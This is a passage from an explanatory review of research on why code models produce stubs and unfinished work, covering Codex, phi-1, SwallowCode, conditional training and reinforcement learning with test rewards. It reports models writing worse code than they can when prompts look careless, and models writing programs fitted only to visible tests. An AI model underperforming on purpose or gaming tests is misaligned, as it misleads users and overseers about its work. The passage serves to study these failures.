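Chen and colleagues tested whether Codex also responds to signs of careless work that are less obvious than a stub. They gave Codex models of several sizes prompts with and without subtle bugs, then used tests to compare the resulting programs. When the prompt contained bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code.

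They called this *misalignment*, and informally defined a misaligned system as one that is "capable" of a task people want it to do but "chooses" not to do it. The quotation marks are theirs, and the definition does not require a motive. A system that lacks the ability is merely incompetent. By this definition, the `pass` that Codex wrote for the prime-number function looks like misalignment, because Codex wrote correct programs from the same prompt.

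The definition is hard to apply to random samples. Codex solved the prime-number problem in three of eight attempts, and most of its failures were ordinary programming mistakes. If one success makes a model "capable", nearly every mistake on a solvable problem counts as misalignment. The term "misalignment" is more useful when the success rate depends on a change to the prompt that doesn't affect the task's difficulty, as it did in the experiments with bugs and unrelated stubs.

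Buggy prompts hurt the performance of larger Codex models more than that of smaller ones, and Chen and colleagues warned that the problem would probably get worse with scale. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a paper on tasks where larger models do worse, adds that the larger models still wrote more correct code overall. It describes the growing drop in performance from buggy prompts as "unwanted imitation". In the training text, further bugs are more likely to follow buggy code than clean code, so a model that predicts the text well should reproduce this pattern. A larger model may also be better at detecting subtle bugs, which would give it more evidence that the author is careless.

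The gap in pass rate between clean and buggy prompts can grow with model size even if every model is equally sensitive to bugs. If bugs halved every model's pass rate, a model that normally solves 2% of the problems would lose 1 percentage point, and one that normally solves 28.8% would lose 14.4. To show that larger models imitate more, the proportional loss would also have to grow.

Bugs in the prompt can also cause failures. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested two CodeGen models and two InCoder models on half-written functions. On a set of HumanEval problems, the models completed 41.1%–54.9% correctly when the first half was clean, but only 0.5%–3.1% when it contained a potential bug. On a second set of problems, the scores fell from 24.1%–37.8% to 1.2%–4.3%.

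The researchers found that the models' most common completions often stayed the same after the bug. The models continued as if the code were clean, so the usual ending no longer fitted what came before it. On the imitation account, a model responds to the bug by writing like a careless author, but these models seem to have failed because they did not respond to it enough. The researchers also suggest that a model may detect a bug but fail to work around it, since good code rarely contains such workarounds. A lower pass rate after a bug is therefore not enough to show that a model is imitating bad code.

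Stubs are easier to interpret. If the prompt contains an unrelated `pass` and the model writes another, it has clearly responded to the prompt, and it could have made a real attempt without a difficult workaround.

### Instructions against the rest of the prompt

The instruction to write correct code did not remove the effect of the bugs in Codex's prompt. One reason could be that Codex was trained to continue code, which did little to teach it to follow instructions in comments. Comments that ask for correct code may well appear in files with many bugs.

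A function name in the prompt can override a clear description of the task. Jones and Steinhardt took simple arithmetic requests that Codex always got right and added a function name that contradicted each request. For example, they asked for a function called `product_plus_2` that adds its inputs. Over 90 such prompts, Codex's accuracy fell from 100% to less than 5%. In 52% to 80% of cases, depending on where the name appeared, Codex wrote what the name suggested. A name like `exercise_template` might similarly lead a model to write a stub, but the experiment did not test this.

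A model can also leave out part of a request because the request is difficult. The same researchers asked Codex to delete files that import all the software packages named in the prompt. With one or two packages, Codex got 90% of the prompts right. With three or more, it deleted the wrong files on at least 80% of prompts, often because it checked for any one of the packages or only the first. These programs look finished but leave out most of the condition. Because the failures appeared as the condition grew longer, limited ability is a more likely cause here than imitation of unfinished code.

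Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested instructions on more recent models in December 2025. They used GPT-5-nano, Qwen2.5-Coder, Phi-4, OpenCoder and Ministral, all of them small by current standards. The 148 tasks came from the hardest part of BigCodeBench, a collection of realistic Python problems, in a version that words each task as a short request like one a user might write. The team compared five prompts:

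| Prompt | Tests shown | Instruction about the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | None |
| Full tests | All | None |
| Full tests, use forbidden | All | Do not use them |
| Partial tests | About half | None |
| Partial tests, use forbidden | About half | Do not use them |

With five attempts per task, the models solved 29.1% to 37.2% of the tasks when they could not see the tests and 57.4% to 72.3% when they could see all of them. The higher range held whether or not the prompt forbade using the tests, and some models did better when it did. Showing only half of the tests reduced the benefit but did not remove it. The researchers read a selection of the programs and found that the models most often adapted by refining their code to fit the tests.

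Extra attempts help with problems that a model can already solve occasionally. If the tests had only made the models more consistent, the gain from the tests should therefore have been smaller with five attempts than with one. It remained large, so the tests probably gave the models information that the short request left out, such as the expected format of a result.

These results suggest that including a precise description of what the finished program must do is a practical way to get finished work. They are weaker evidence on whether an instruction can prevent stubs. Ignoring the ban on tests led to better programs because the tests were useful, but a model has no similar gain from ignoring an instruction to leave no placeholders. Such an instruction might therefore work better than the ban on tests, though it also puts words such as "TODO" into the prompt, which the model could copy.

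### Counting finished programs

Nearly all these experiments measure success with tests, and a program can pass its tests while still leaving out part of the task. Allamanis and Yin (2025), in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, developed a way to find such programs. A language model reads a generated program and a correct reference program, then writes inputs that might make them behave differently. Software runs both programs on those inputs, and the model uses the results to choose the next inputs. A final check removes differences that don't matter, such as the order of a list when the task doesn't specify one.

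Researchers generated about 10,000 programs for a recent set of Python problems. Of the programs that passed all the original tests, 24% behaved differently from the reference solution, or about 19% after allowing for errors in the final check. Many of the differences may come from simple mistakes or appear only on unusual inputs that few users would try. But a program that overlooks a case in the request is partly unfinished, and a prompt could raise the pass rate without making such omissions less common.

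An experiment with a current model could use new problems, keep the temperature fixed, and compare an ordinary prompt with versions that add an exercise heading, a "solutions" file name, an unrelated stub or an instruction to leave no placeholders. Running it on both the base model and the assistant built from it would show whether post-training weakens the effect of the surrounding text. Researchers could report the share of stubs, which are much easier to count than missing cases, alongside the pass rate. This would distinguish a prompt that gets the model to attempt more problems from one that helps it solve them.

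## Experiments that change the training text

If models write stubs because programmers did, then the same kind of model should finish more often when its training text has fewer gaps. Researchers can test this by changing the documents, retraining the model on the same next-token prediction task, and comparing the results. A large improvement would show that unfinished output depends on the training text and is not an inevitable result of next-token prediction.

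Suppose a stub follows 20% of the function descriptions in a corpus, and a filter removes 90% of those stubs, along with their descriptions, and nothing else. The share falls to 0.02/0.82, or 2.4%, and a model that fits the new corpus should write stubs about that often. The experiments described here all change more than this. Most also make the text more like the benchmark, and some replace human code with code written by a stronger model.

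### Functions that pass their tests

Chen and colleagues suspected that much of Codex's training text was a poor match for HumanEval. Python files on GitHub include class definitions, configuration files, scripts and stored data, while each HumanEval task is to write one standalone function. The team therefore trained Codex further on correct standalone functions and called the result Codex-S.

About 10,000 of the problems came from websites for programming contests and interview practice. These sites hide many of their tests, so the team built tests from the examples in the problem statements and extracted more by submitting wrong solutions. Another 40,000 or so came from open-source projects that run their own tests automatically. While those tests ran, the team recorded the inputs and outputs of every function and turned these into new tests. They could use only functions that take an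 input and return an output, which should exclude most stubs.

Codex then made 100 attempts at each problem. If none passed, the team dropped the problem as too ambiguous or too hard. They repeated this check several times to remove functions whose results changed from run to run.

The extra training still used next-token prediction, with the loss computed on the reference solution but not the prompt. Tests were used to help select the examples, but not to score what Codex-S wrote during training.

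With one sample per problem, Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval, compared with 28.8% for Codex. With 100 samples, Codex-S solved 77.5%, while the paper gives both 70.2% and 72.3% for Codex. Averaged over models of different sizes, the gains were 6.5 percentage points with one sample and 15.1 with 100.

Fewer stubs could explain part of the gain with one sample, but they are a poor explanation for the gain with 100 samples. If 10% of a model's programs are stubs, replacing them all gives it 100 real attempts at a problem instead of 90. That barely changes the chance that at least one passes, unless the stubs are concentrated on a few problems. Codex-S probably also gave more probability to solutions that Codex rarely produced. The format of the training problems may have helped too, because the team laid them out like HumanEval prompts.

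### Textbooks and exercises

In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced most of the usual code corpus after looking at random files from standard datasets and finding many of them unhelpful for learning to program. Many files depended on other files and only set constants or configured buttons and windows. Useful algorithms were often buried in long, poorly documented functions. One example printed in the paper gives nearly twenty variables a starting value, such as zero or an empty list, and computes nothing. It may be complete within its own project, but it offers little practice in solving a problem.

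The team had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code files by their educational value for a beginner. They trained a simple classifier to predict these ratings and used it to filter 35 million files, keeping about 6 billion of 35 billion tokens. They then used GPT-3.5 to write Python textbooks of just under a billion tokens, and about 880,000 short exercises with solutions. The team trained the base model, phi-1-base, on the filtered code and the textbooks. They made phi-1 by *fine-tuning* this model, or training it further on a smaller dataset, which here was the exercises.

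| Training text | HumanEval, 350 million parameters | HumanEval, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 12.2% | – |
| Filtered code | 17.7% | – |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 20.1% | 29% |
| The same, then exercises | 45% | 50.6% |

The model trained on unfiltered code stopped improving at 12.2%, even with 96,000 steps of training, while the one trained on filtered code reached 17.7% in only 36,000 steps.

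The largest gain came from the exercises, although they contain only about 180 million tokens. They also change what follows a docstring more directly than the rest of the data does. In a GitHub file the next line may be a stub, but each exercise continues with a solution, so fine-tuning on the exercises should make stubs rare. It also trains the model on many short Python problems, which is a simpler explanation for most of the gain.

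One of the team's examples does look like a change from unfinished to finished work. The task was to simulate 30 rounds of a game in which three players pick random numbers. Phi-1-base listed variables for the players, their points and the number of rounds, but wrote no code to play the game. Phi-1 wrote a loop that draws the numbers and awards the points. Gunasekar and colleagues, who chose the example, present this as better understanding of the prompt.

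Exercises written by GPT-3.5 might also contain close variants of the HumanEval problems, a form of *contamination*. The team found four HumanEval descriptions that shared a run of 13 words with an exercise, and judged all four to be coincidences. They also removed exercises whose code resembled a HumanEval solution and trained phi-1 again. Even after they removed 354,000 exercises, the retrained model scored 45.1%, compared with 41.5% for StarCoder with the "solutions" file name in its prompt.

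Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination does not explain phi-1's performance. Their own breakdown gives a more mixed picture. These are the results when they counted only the closest matches:

| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained without the matches | StarCoder with the file name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 with a close match in the exercises | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 without one | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |

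Phi-1's lead over StarCoder came entirely from problems that resembled its exercises. The retrained model kept most of that lead, so phi-1 had not simply memorised the matching answers. On the other problems phi-1 matched StarCoder, which is still a good result for a model less than a tenth of StarCoder's size.

The team also wrote 50 unusual problems and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, so phi-1's 17-point lead on HumanEval (without the added file name) shrank to one point. Phi-1-base scored 37%, so the exercises helped on new problems as well. GPT-4 gave partial credit, however, so the scores don't show how many programs were complete.

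A successor, phi-1.5, was trained on synthetic text about general knowledge as well as code. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), it scored 34.1% on HumanEval, while a version trained only on filtered web data scored 17.2%. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) argues that organising synthetic textbooks as whole books makes them more useful in *mid-training*, a late stage of pretraining that uses selected data.

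### Rewriting code so that it runs alone

A filter throws away everything in a rejected file, including the parts that were fine. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, had a language model repair files instead. They started with Python code from The Stack v2 and produced a corpus called SwallowCode in four steps:

1. They removed files that break the rules of Python's grammar, which cut 41 million files to 37 million.
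2. They ran *pylint*, a program that checks code for likely errors and poor style, and removed files that scored below 7 out of 10. About 24 million remained.
3. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrote each file in a consistent style, with clear names, docstrings and error handling.
4. The same model rewrote the result as self-contained code. It supplied missing definitions, chose faster algorithms and replaced trivial snippets with more useful ones.

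After each step, the team trained a fresh copy of the base model Llama-3.1-8B on another 50 billion tokens. Code made up 16% of this text, and everything else stayed the same. They tested the models on HumanEval and on HumanEval+, which has the same problems with many more tests.

| Code in the training text | HumanEval | Change | HumanEval+ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original files | 36.9% | | 31.4% | |
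| After the grammar check | 37.9% | +1.0 | 31.1% | −0.3 |
| After pylint | 39.5% | +1.6 | 33.2% | +2.1 |
| After the style rewrite | 48.6% | +9.2 | 41.1% | +7.9 |
| After the self-contained rewrite | 54.0% | +5.4 | 48.1% | +7.0 |

Rewriting helped far more than filtering. Training on Stack-Edu, a corpus other researchers filtered for educational value, gave 37.0% on HumanEval, about the same as training on the original files. With Qwen2-7B as the starting model, SwallowCode gave 49.6% and Stack-Edu gave 39.3%.

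The self-contained rewrite is the step most relevant to unfinished output. Fujii and colleagues added it after finding that models trained on the style-rewritten code still called functions they had not defined and imported libraries that do not exist. This is the "fragment with missing context" described earlier. Supplying the missing definitions should help if the models learned this from files that depend on other files, and scores did rise. But the same step also improved the algorithms and removed trivial code, and the team didn't test these changes separately. They also didn't report how often the final model still called undefined functions.

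The style rewrite produced the larger gain on both benchmarks. It added docstrings to functions, which made the corpus look more like HumanEval's prompts. A much larger model wrote the new text, so Llama-3.1-8B may also have learned some of that model's programming ability. The team argues that the gains do not come from copying the larger model's ability to follow instructions, because SwallowCode contains only code, but this does not show how much came from imitating better code. HumanEval may also have been in the larger model's training data. A search of SwallowCode found no copies or near-copies of the HumanEval prompts, but it could have missed reworded problems.

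The team paid little attention to placeholders in the pipeline. They switched off pylint's W0511 warning, which flags "TODO" and "FIXME" comments. Their prompt for the style rewrite used a placeholder to show the expected format, a sample function whose body was the comment "Your improved code here" and the word `pass`. Models readily copy from their prompts, so some rewritten files may contain the same two lines, although the team does not mention finding any.

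Models trained on the rewritten code also tended to follow its naming style when the prompt specified a different name, as the imitation explanation would predict. Many functions in MBPP have unusual names, such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, which the models changed to the standard lower-case form. The tests then called functions that did not exist, so scores fell by about 10 points.

A model trained on equal amounts of code from before and after the style rewrite scored 41.2% on HumanEval, closer to the 39.5% for unrewritten code than to the 48.6% for rewritten code. Adding good examples may therefore do less than replacing poor ones, though this was a single training run.

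### Removing flaws and counting them in the output

Test scores do not show whether a model reproduces a particular habit. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, measured this more directly by counting the same flaws in the training text and in the output. They collected 4.4 million Python functions with descriptions and checked them with Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known kinds of flaw. It flagged 4.98% of the functions, most often for poor practice, such as opening a file without stating its text encoding. Two of the researchers reviewed 400 of the warnings and found 97.75% of them correct.

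The team fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a small code model, on all the functions. They fine-tuned another copy on only the functions that had not been flagged and had no syntax errors. They then had both copies write the same set of 551,641 functions.

| | All functions | Flawed functions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a flaw | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with a syntax error | 7.13% | 6.68% |
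| HumanEval, one sample | 51% | 50% |

The flaw rate fell by almost two-thirds, while the HumanEval score hardly changed. In one case, the description specified a hash (a scrambled code that stands for the original) of a vehicle's listing number. The copy trained on everything used MD5, an insecure method, and the other used SHA-256. Both functions met the description, so a functional test would not have detected the difference.

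This is strong evidence that a model can learn flaws from its training text and that cleaning the text can reduce them without making the model less able. But imitation does not explain every flaw. Method calls with missing parentheses and `if` statements with two identical branches were rare in the programmers' original functions but common in the model's output. Cleaning still reduced flaws in the category that includes them, from about 48,000 in the first copy's output to about 14,000 in the second's. The remaining flaws may partly come from DeepSeek-Coder's original pretraining, which the team could not clean.

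Improta and colleagues removed functions containing only `pass` before training either copy, so they could not measure stubs in the same way. They also deleted comments inside the code, which would have included most "TODO" notes. The results therefore support the imitation explanation by analogy, from insecure or careless code to missing code.

### Labels instead of filters

Poor documents can still teach a model something. A file with three stubs may also contain thirty good functions, and even a stub's description shows how programmers name things. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, kept such text and labelled it. Their method, *conditional training*, works as follows:

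1. An automatic scorer rates each sentence of prose or line of code.
2. The researchers put a "good" marker before text that scores above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest.
3. The model learns to predict the next token as usual, with the markers as part of the text.
4. When someone uses the model, the software starts the output with the "good" marker.

The method works because the model no longer has to fit one average over good and bad text. It learns which continuations follow each marker. Suppose again that 20% of function descriptions lead to a stub, and that a checker labels whole functions. It correctly marks 95% of the stubs as bad, but also marks 5% of the finished functions as bad. The chance of a stub after a "good" marker is

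0.20 × 0.05 / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.01 / 0.77 ≈ 1.3%

After a "bad" marker, the stub rate is 0.19/0.23, or 83%. Deleting every function the checker marked as bad would also lower the stub rate to 1.3%, but it would discard 23% of the functions. With labels, the model can still learn vocabulary, libraries and common designs from that 23%.

Korbak and colleagues tested the method on small models with 124 million parameters, to see whether it reduced offensive language, personal information and violations of Python's style guide. For offensive language, an automatic classifier gave an ordinary model's output an average score of 0.0141, and the output of the model trained with labels 0.0011. Of the methods they tried against offensive language, labels also kept the model's predictions closest to GPT-3's, which the team used as a rough measure of general ability. Filtering reduced style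 violations in code more than labels did. Neither result is strong evidence about stubs, because a line with only `pass` can follow the style guide.

Korbak and colleagues also compared models trained with labels from the start of pretraining with models that had ordinary pretraining and then a shorter period of training with labels. The models that had labels from the start behaved as well or better on all three tasks. If the same is true of stubs, the habit of writing them could be harder to remove after pretraining than to prevent during it.

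A label can also give a document's source rather than its quality. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the source website before each document for the first 90% of training. The model saw the name but did not have to predict it. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. They call this method MeCo.

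A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten question-answering and reasoning tasks. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match it. Although the two models then did equally well on these tasks, the ordinary one predicted ordinary text better, with a *perplexity* of 12.9 compared with 13.3. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

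Website names could also steer the output. With no examples in the prompt, the MeCo model answered 54.7% of a set of common-sense questions correctly. Adding the name of a trivia site raised this to 60.9%, while adding the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. In another test, the researchers added suitable website names, some invented, to all ten tasks. The MeCo model's average rose by 0.5 points, compared with only 0.1 for the ordinary model. A model seems to respond better to such labels if its training text contained them, which may also be why StarCoder responded to a file name.

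The last 10% of MeCo's training uses text without website names. When Gao and colleagues left this part out and tested the model without the names, it scored 28.8% on one set of science questions, compared with 42.7% for the ordinary model. But if labels were used to prevent stubs, unlabelled training on a mixed corpus would also teach the model to write stubs at the usual rate whenever the label is missing. To avoid this, the software could always supply the "good" marker, as Korbak and colleagues did, or the last part of training could use only finished work. Neither team tested either approach on incomplete code.

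### The length of prose

Length is the easiest sign of completeness to measure in prose. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked why models that could read 100,000 tokens struggled to write more than about 2,000 words. They varied the fine-tuning examples and found that the longest answers in those examples limited how much the model would write.

The team then built a set of 6,000 examples with answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words by having a model plan each answer and write it one part at a time. Models fine-tuned on these examples could write more than 10,000 words.

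Next-token prediction readily explains the result. If every example answer ends within 2,000 words, the model learns to predict the end marker by then. The limit is unlikely to come from the pretraining corpus, since such corpora contain many long documents. The result supports one of the rival explanations for skeleton answers, that post-training examples are a source of short answers. However, a long report can still repeat itself or leave out what the user asked for, so a higher word count is only indirect evidence of more complete work.

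### How many stubs the score gains would require

Apart from the study by Improta and colleagues, the code experiments mostly report test scores. The earlier calculation for StarCoder's file name also works here. It gives the share of the original programs that must have been stubs if turning them into real attempts were the only cause of each gain:

| Change to the training text | HumanEval before | HumanEval after | Share of stubs required |
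|---|---|---|---|
| Codex to Codex-S | 28.8% | 37.7% | 24% |
| Filtering for phi-1, 350 million parameters | 12.2% | 17.7% | 31% |
| Exercises for phi-1, 1.3 billion parameters | 29% | 50.6% | 43% |
| SwallowCode's style rewrite | 39.5% | 48.6% | 19% |
| SwallowCode's self-contained rewrite | 48.6% | 54.0% | 10% |

Most of these shares look too high. Jones and Steinhardt found `pass` in 9.7% of the programs that a version of Codex wrote under ordinary prompts. If the original Codex had the same rate and every such program was a stub, removing them would have raised its score from 28.8% to 31.9%. That increase is about a third of Codex-S's gain. Better algorithms, familiar problem types and a closer match to the benchmark's format probably account for much of the rest.

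The 10% figure for the self-contained rewrite is more plausible, especially if it includes programs that fail because they call an undefined function. Fujii and colleagues have published the models from their experiments, so anyone could check this by giving each model the same prompts and counting empty bodies, placeholder comments and calls to functions that don't exist.

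## Experiments that add a test of the finished task

A grader can improve results even if the model stays the same. The largest Codex model scored 28.8% on HumanEval with one sample per problem, and 70.2% when the tests were used to pick a working program from 100 samples. Chen and colleagues did no training between the two measurements, so the model could already write working programs for most of the problems.

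Suppose a model responds to a prompt with a stub 22% of the time, a working program 30% of the time and a faulty program 48% of the time. A single sample fails 70% of the time, but ten samples include at least one working program 97% of the time. Chen, Huang and colleagues proved that selecting the best of several samples in this way works only if the model has good coverage.

The 70.2% figure depends on having the tests. A programmer who uses a model for autocompletion usually has none and sees only one suggestion. Chen and colleagues found that Codex-S scored 37.7% with one sample and 77.5% when they used the tests to pick from 100. When they instead picked the sample with the highest average log probability per token, the score was 44.5%, a gain about a sixth as large as the one from using the tests.

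Stubs are easier to reject than faulty programs, because a short script can find them without running them. In the example above, discarding every stub and sampling again would raise the share of working programs from 30% to 38%, but the other 62% would still be faulty.

### Training on test results

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses the tests during training, so that the user doesn't need them later. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the general method. For code, a typical version works as follows:

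1. The training software takes a batch of programming problems, and the current model writes several programs for each.
2. The software runs the tests. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise.
3. The software subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward for the same problem, from each program's reward. The result is the program's *advantage*.
4. It adjusts the model to make the tokens of programs with a positive advantage more likely and those of programs with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on each adjustment keeps the model from changing too much at once.
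5. The updated model writes new programs, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the model writes eight programs for one problem, of which two work, two are stubs and four are faulty. The average reward is 0.25, so each working program has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. The `pass` in a stub becomes less likely because the whole program failed, whereas pretraining made that token more likely whenever a programmer had written it. The model also learns from its own programs here, including ones that start with a token no programmer would have chosen.

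If all eight programs fail, they all have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This would happen often on hard problems. At the 0.5% success rate that Codex had on one HumanEval problem, a batch of eight contains no working program 96% of the time.

### How far a reward can shift the odds

Some versions of this training subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. They maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, where β sets the strength of the penalty. For a prompt x and a program y with reward r(x, y), the best possible new model is

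p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call the right-hand side p*. The quantity to maximise can then be rewritten as

β log Z(x) − β · KL(p_new ‖ p*)

Training cannot change the first term, and the second is smallest when p_new equals p*.

With a reward of 1 for passing and β = 0.25, the formula multiplies the probability of every working program by e⁴, or 54.6, before rescaling:

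| Kind of program | Before training | Weight | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 30% | 0.30 × 54.6 = 16.38 | 96% |
| Faulty | 48% | 0.48 | 3% |
| Stub | 22% | 0.22 | 1% |

Stubs almost disappear, although they receive the same reward as faulty programs. The result depends heavily on how often the model succeeded before training. If working programs had started with only 0.01% of the probability, the same reward would raise them to about 0.5%, or to 69% with a weaker penalty of β = 0.1. A program that starts with zero probability stays at zero for any β.

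As β approaches zero, the formula leaves only the working programs, in the same proportions as in the base model. Sampling from the base model until a program passes would give the same mix, so in this ideal case training removes the need for repeated sampling later.

The formula also implies that training never lowers the pass rate on any problem. Actual training can lower it, because the model learns from a limited number of samples, and a change that helps on one problem can hurt on another.

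### A training run on mathematics problems

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems. An answer received a reward of 1 if the final result was correct and 0 otherwise. The model worked on 128 problems at a time and wrote eight answers of up to 8,192 tokens to each, at a temperature of 1. The team left out the penalty for moving away from the base model.

On the training problems, the share of correct first attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. But the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 256 attempts fell as training went on. The model became more reliable on some problems but no longer solved some others even once in 256 attempts.

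The team compared six versions of the training method, with similar results. On 821 problems from the same source that the models had not trained on, first-attempt scores were 42.6 to 43.9 percentage points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. Writing 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight slightly improved scores with repeated attempts. Adding a small penalty for diverging from the base model made little difference to first attempts but considerably lowered the score with 128 attempts, which is surprising because the penalty should help preserve what the base model could do.

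On these mathematics problems, an answer that stops before its result earns 0, the same as a wrong one, so the training discourages both. The team did not count unfinished answers, and the scores do not show which of the two became less common.

In a similar experiment, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) looked more closely at what reinforcement learning changes. The training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's first-attempt score from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers then had the base model answer the problems again, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

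The result fits what we would expect for stubs, where a single early token can decide whether a function has a body. The researchers also tried *power sampling*, which makes the base model's likely outputs even more likely, but it did not consistently recover the gain. Matching the trained model also required different choices at a few points.

### New ability or better odds

Yue and colleagues argue that this kind of training mostly makes answers the model could already produce more likely. They compared trained models from several teams with the base models those teams had started from. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose to tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. A Qwen model trained on 12,000 programming problems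 followed the same pattern on three code benchmarks.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the curves can cross:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 96% | 0.1% | 48% | 61% |

Training makes the model far more useful to someone who asks once, but a user who has reliable tests and is willing to make 256 attempts would do better with the base model.

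To check for lucky guesses in mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 school-level problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the problems, at least one of these answers had sound reasoning. Guessing is less of a worry in code, where a program has to pass a set of tests, though a wrong program can still pass if the tests are incomplete.

The team also found, in a comparison covering only two problems, that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that it could have written them itself. By contrast, training on answers written by a stronger model raised the score at every number of attempts, so the student model appeared to learn to do something it could not do before.

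*ProRL* (2025) is the best-known reply. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), *ProRL* presents evidence that longer training can uncover behaviour that the base model does not produce even with extensive sampling. The 2026 paper also explains that the dispute is hard to settle because researchers usually cannot tell whether the base model lacked a new behaviour or just produced it rarely.

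A problem that the base model solves 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts. If a trained model then solves it, the result looks like a new ability, although training may only have raised the model's success rate.

Several later experiments found both gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some of them, but it also lost the ability to solve a growing number of problems it could solve before. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised the score at 256 attempts above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower that score.

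*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes this kind of training on a model with a trillion parameters. The share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while first-attempt accuracy kept rising. The paper interprets the early rise as new ability and the later gains in first-attempt accuracy as greater reliability.

The type of reward also matters. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of programming problems that the base model never solved. Ordinary training with a pass-or-fail reward stalled on these because no attempt earned a reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that, with a correct and sufficiently detailed reward, training can teach behaviour to which the base model gives negligible probability. For example, a program that passes six tests out of ten could earn more than a stub,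 so the model could learn from partial solutions before it produces a complete one.

Other papers are closer to the position of Yue and colleagues. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a way to preserve a model's ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's benefit came from preserving that ability, and the paper says that solving new problems still requires something else, such as search or a stronger teacher. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines how models internally represent arithmetic errors and concludes that training changes what the models write but leaves those representations largely unchanged.

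The 2026 evidence shows that training can enable a model to solve some problems it couldn't solve before, especially early on or with a more detailed reward, but can also leave it unable to solve others that it could. Much of the improvement on first attempts comes from answers the base model could already produce.

For unfinished output, the dispute matters mainly on hard tasks. If a model writes a stub for a function it can complete 30% of the time, raising the odds that it completes the function is enough to fix most of the problem. But when the model almost never completes the function, penalising stubs may just replace them with faulty programs.

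### Rewards during pretraining

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) brings rewards into pretraining itself. The model reasons before it predicts the next token of a document, and earns a reward if the prediction matches the actual text. This may teach the model to think harder about what comes next, but the reward doesn't depend on the quality of the finished task, so where a file contains `pass`, the model is rewarded for predicting `pass`.

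*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) used reinforcement learning with a different reward. The researchers trained versions of a model saved partway through pretraining to solve mathematics problems, which raised the scores for both one attempt and 32 attempts. When the model was first trained on worked solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning raised only the one-attempt score. The researchers suggest that the model had less left to discover after training on the solutions.

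They interpret the higher score with 32 attempts as evidence that the model can do more than before. However, in experiments by Yue and colleagues, the base models often needed more than 32 attempts to overtake the trained ones, so a test with several hundred attempts would be more convincing.

Researchers could use the same method to reward a half-pretrained model for writing finished programs. That would show whether an early reward prevents the habit of writing stubs, or whether later pretraining on ordinary code brings it back.

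### A grader completes only what it checks

A reward does not discourage gaps that the grader cannot detect. Suppose the tests in the earlier example only checked whether a file runs without an error, and every faulty program crashed. A file containing only a stub would pass, so stubs would earn the reward too. With β = 0.25, their share would rise from 22% to 42%.

Better tests would remove the stubs but could still miss other omissions. Suppose 40% of working programs come with documentation and the tests don't check for it. The formula raises the probability of all working programs by the same factor, so 40% of them would still have documentation after training.

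A model that can see the tests may also write code that works only on those tests. Ben Sghaier and colleagues cite evaluations in which Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed to work more generally. The higher pass rates in their own experiment do not show how many programs were written only for the tests. But some of the gain must have been more general, because part of it remained when the models saw only about half of the tests and still had to pass the rest.

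### Passing the tests and being ready to merge

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with what a software project would accept. Its *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to complete each task without seeing the original developers' tests.

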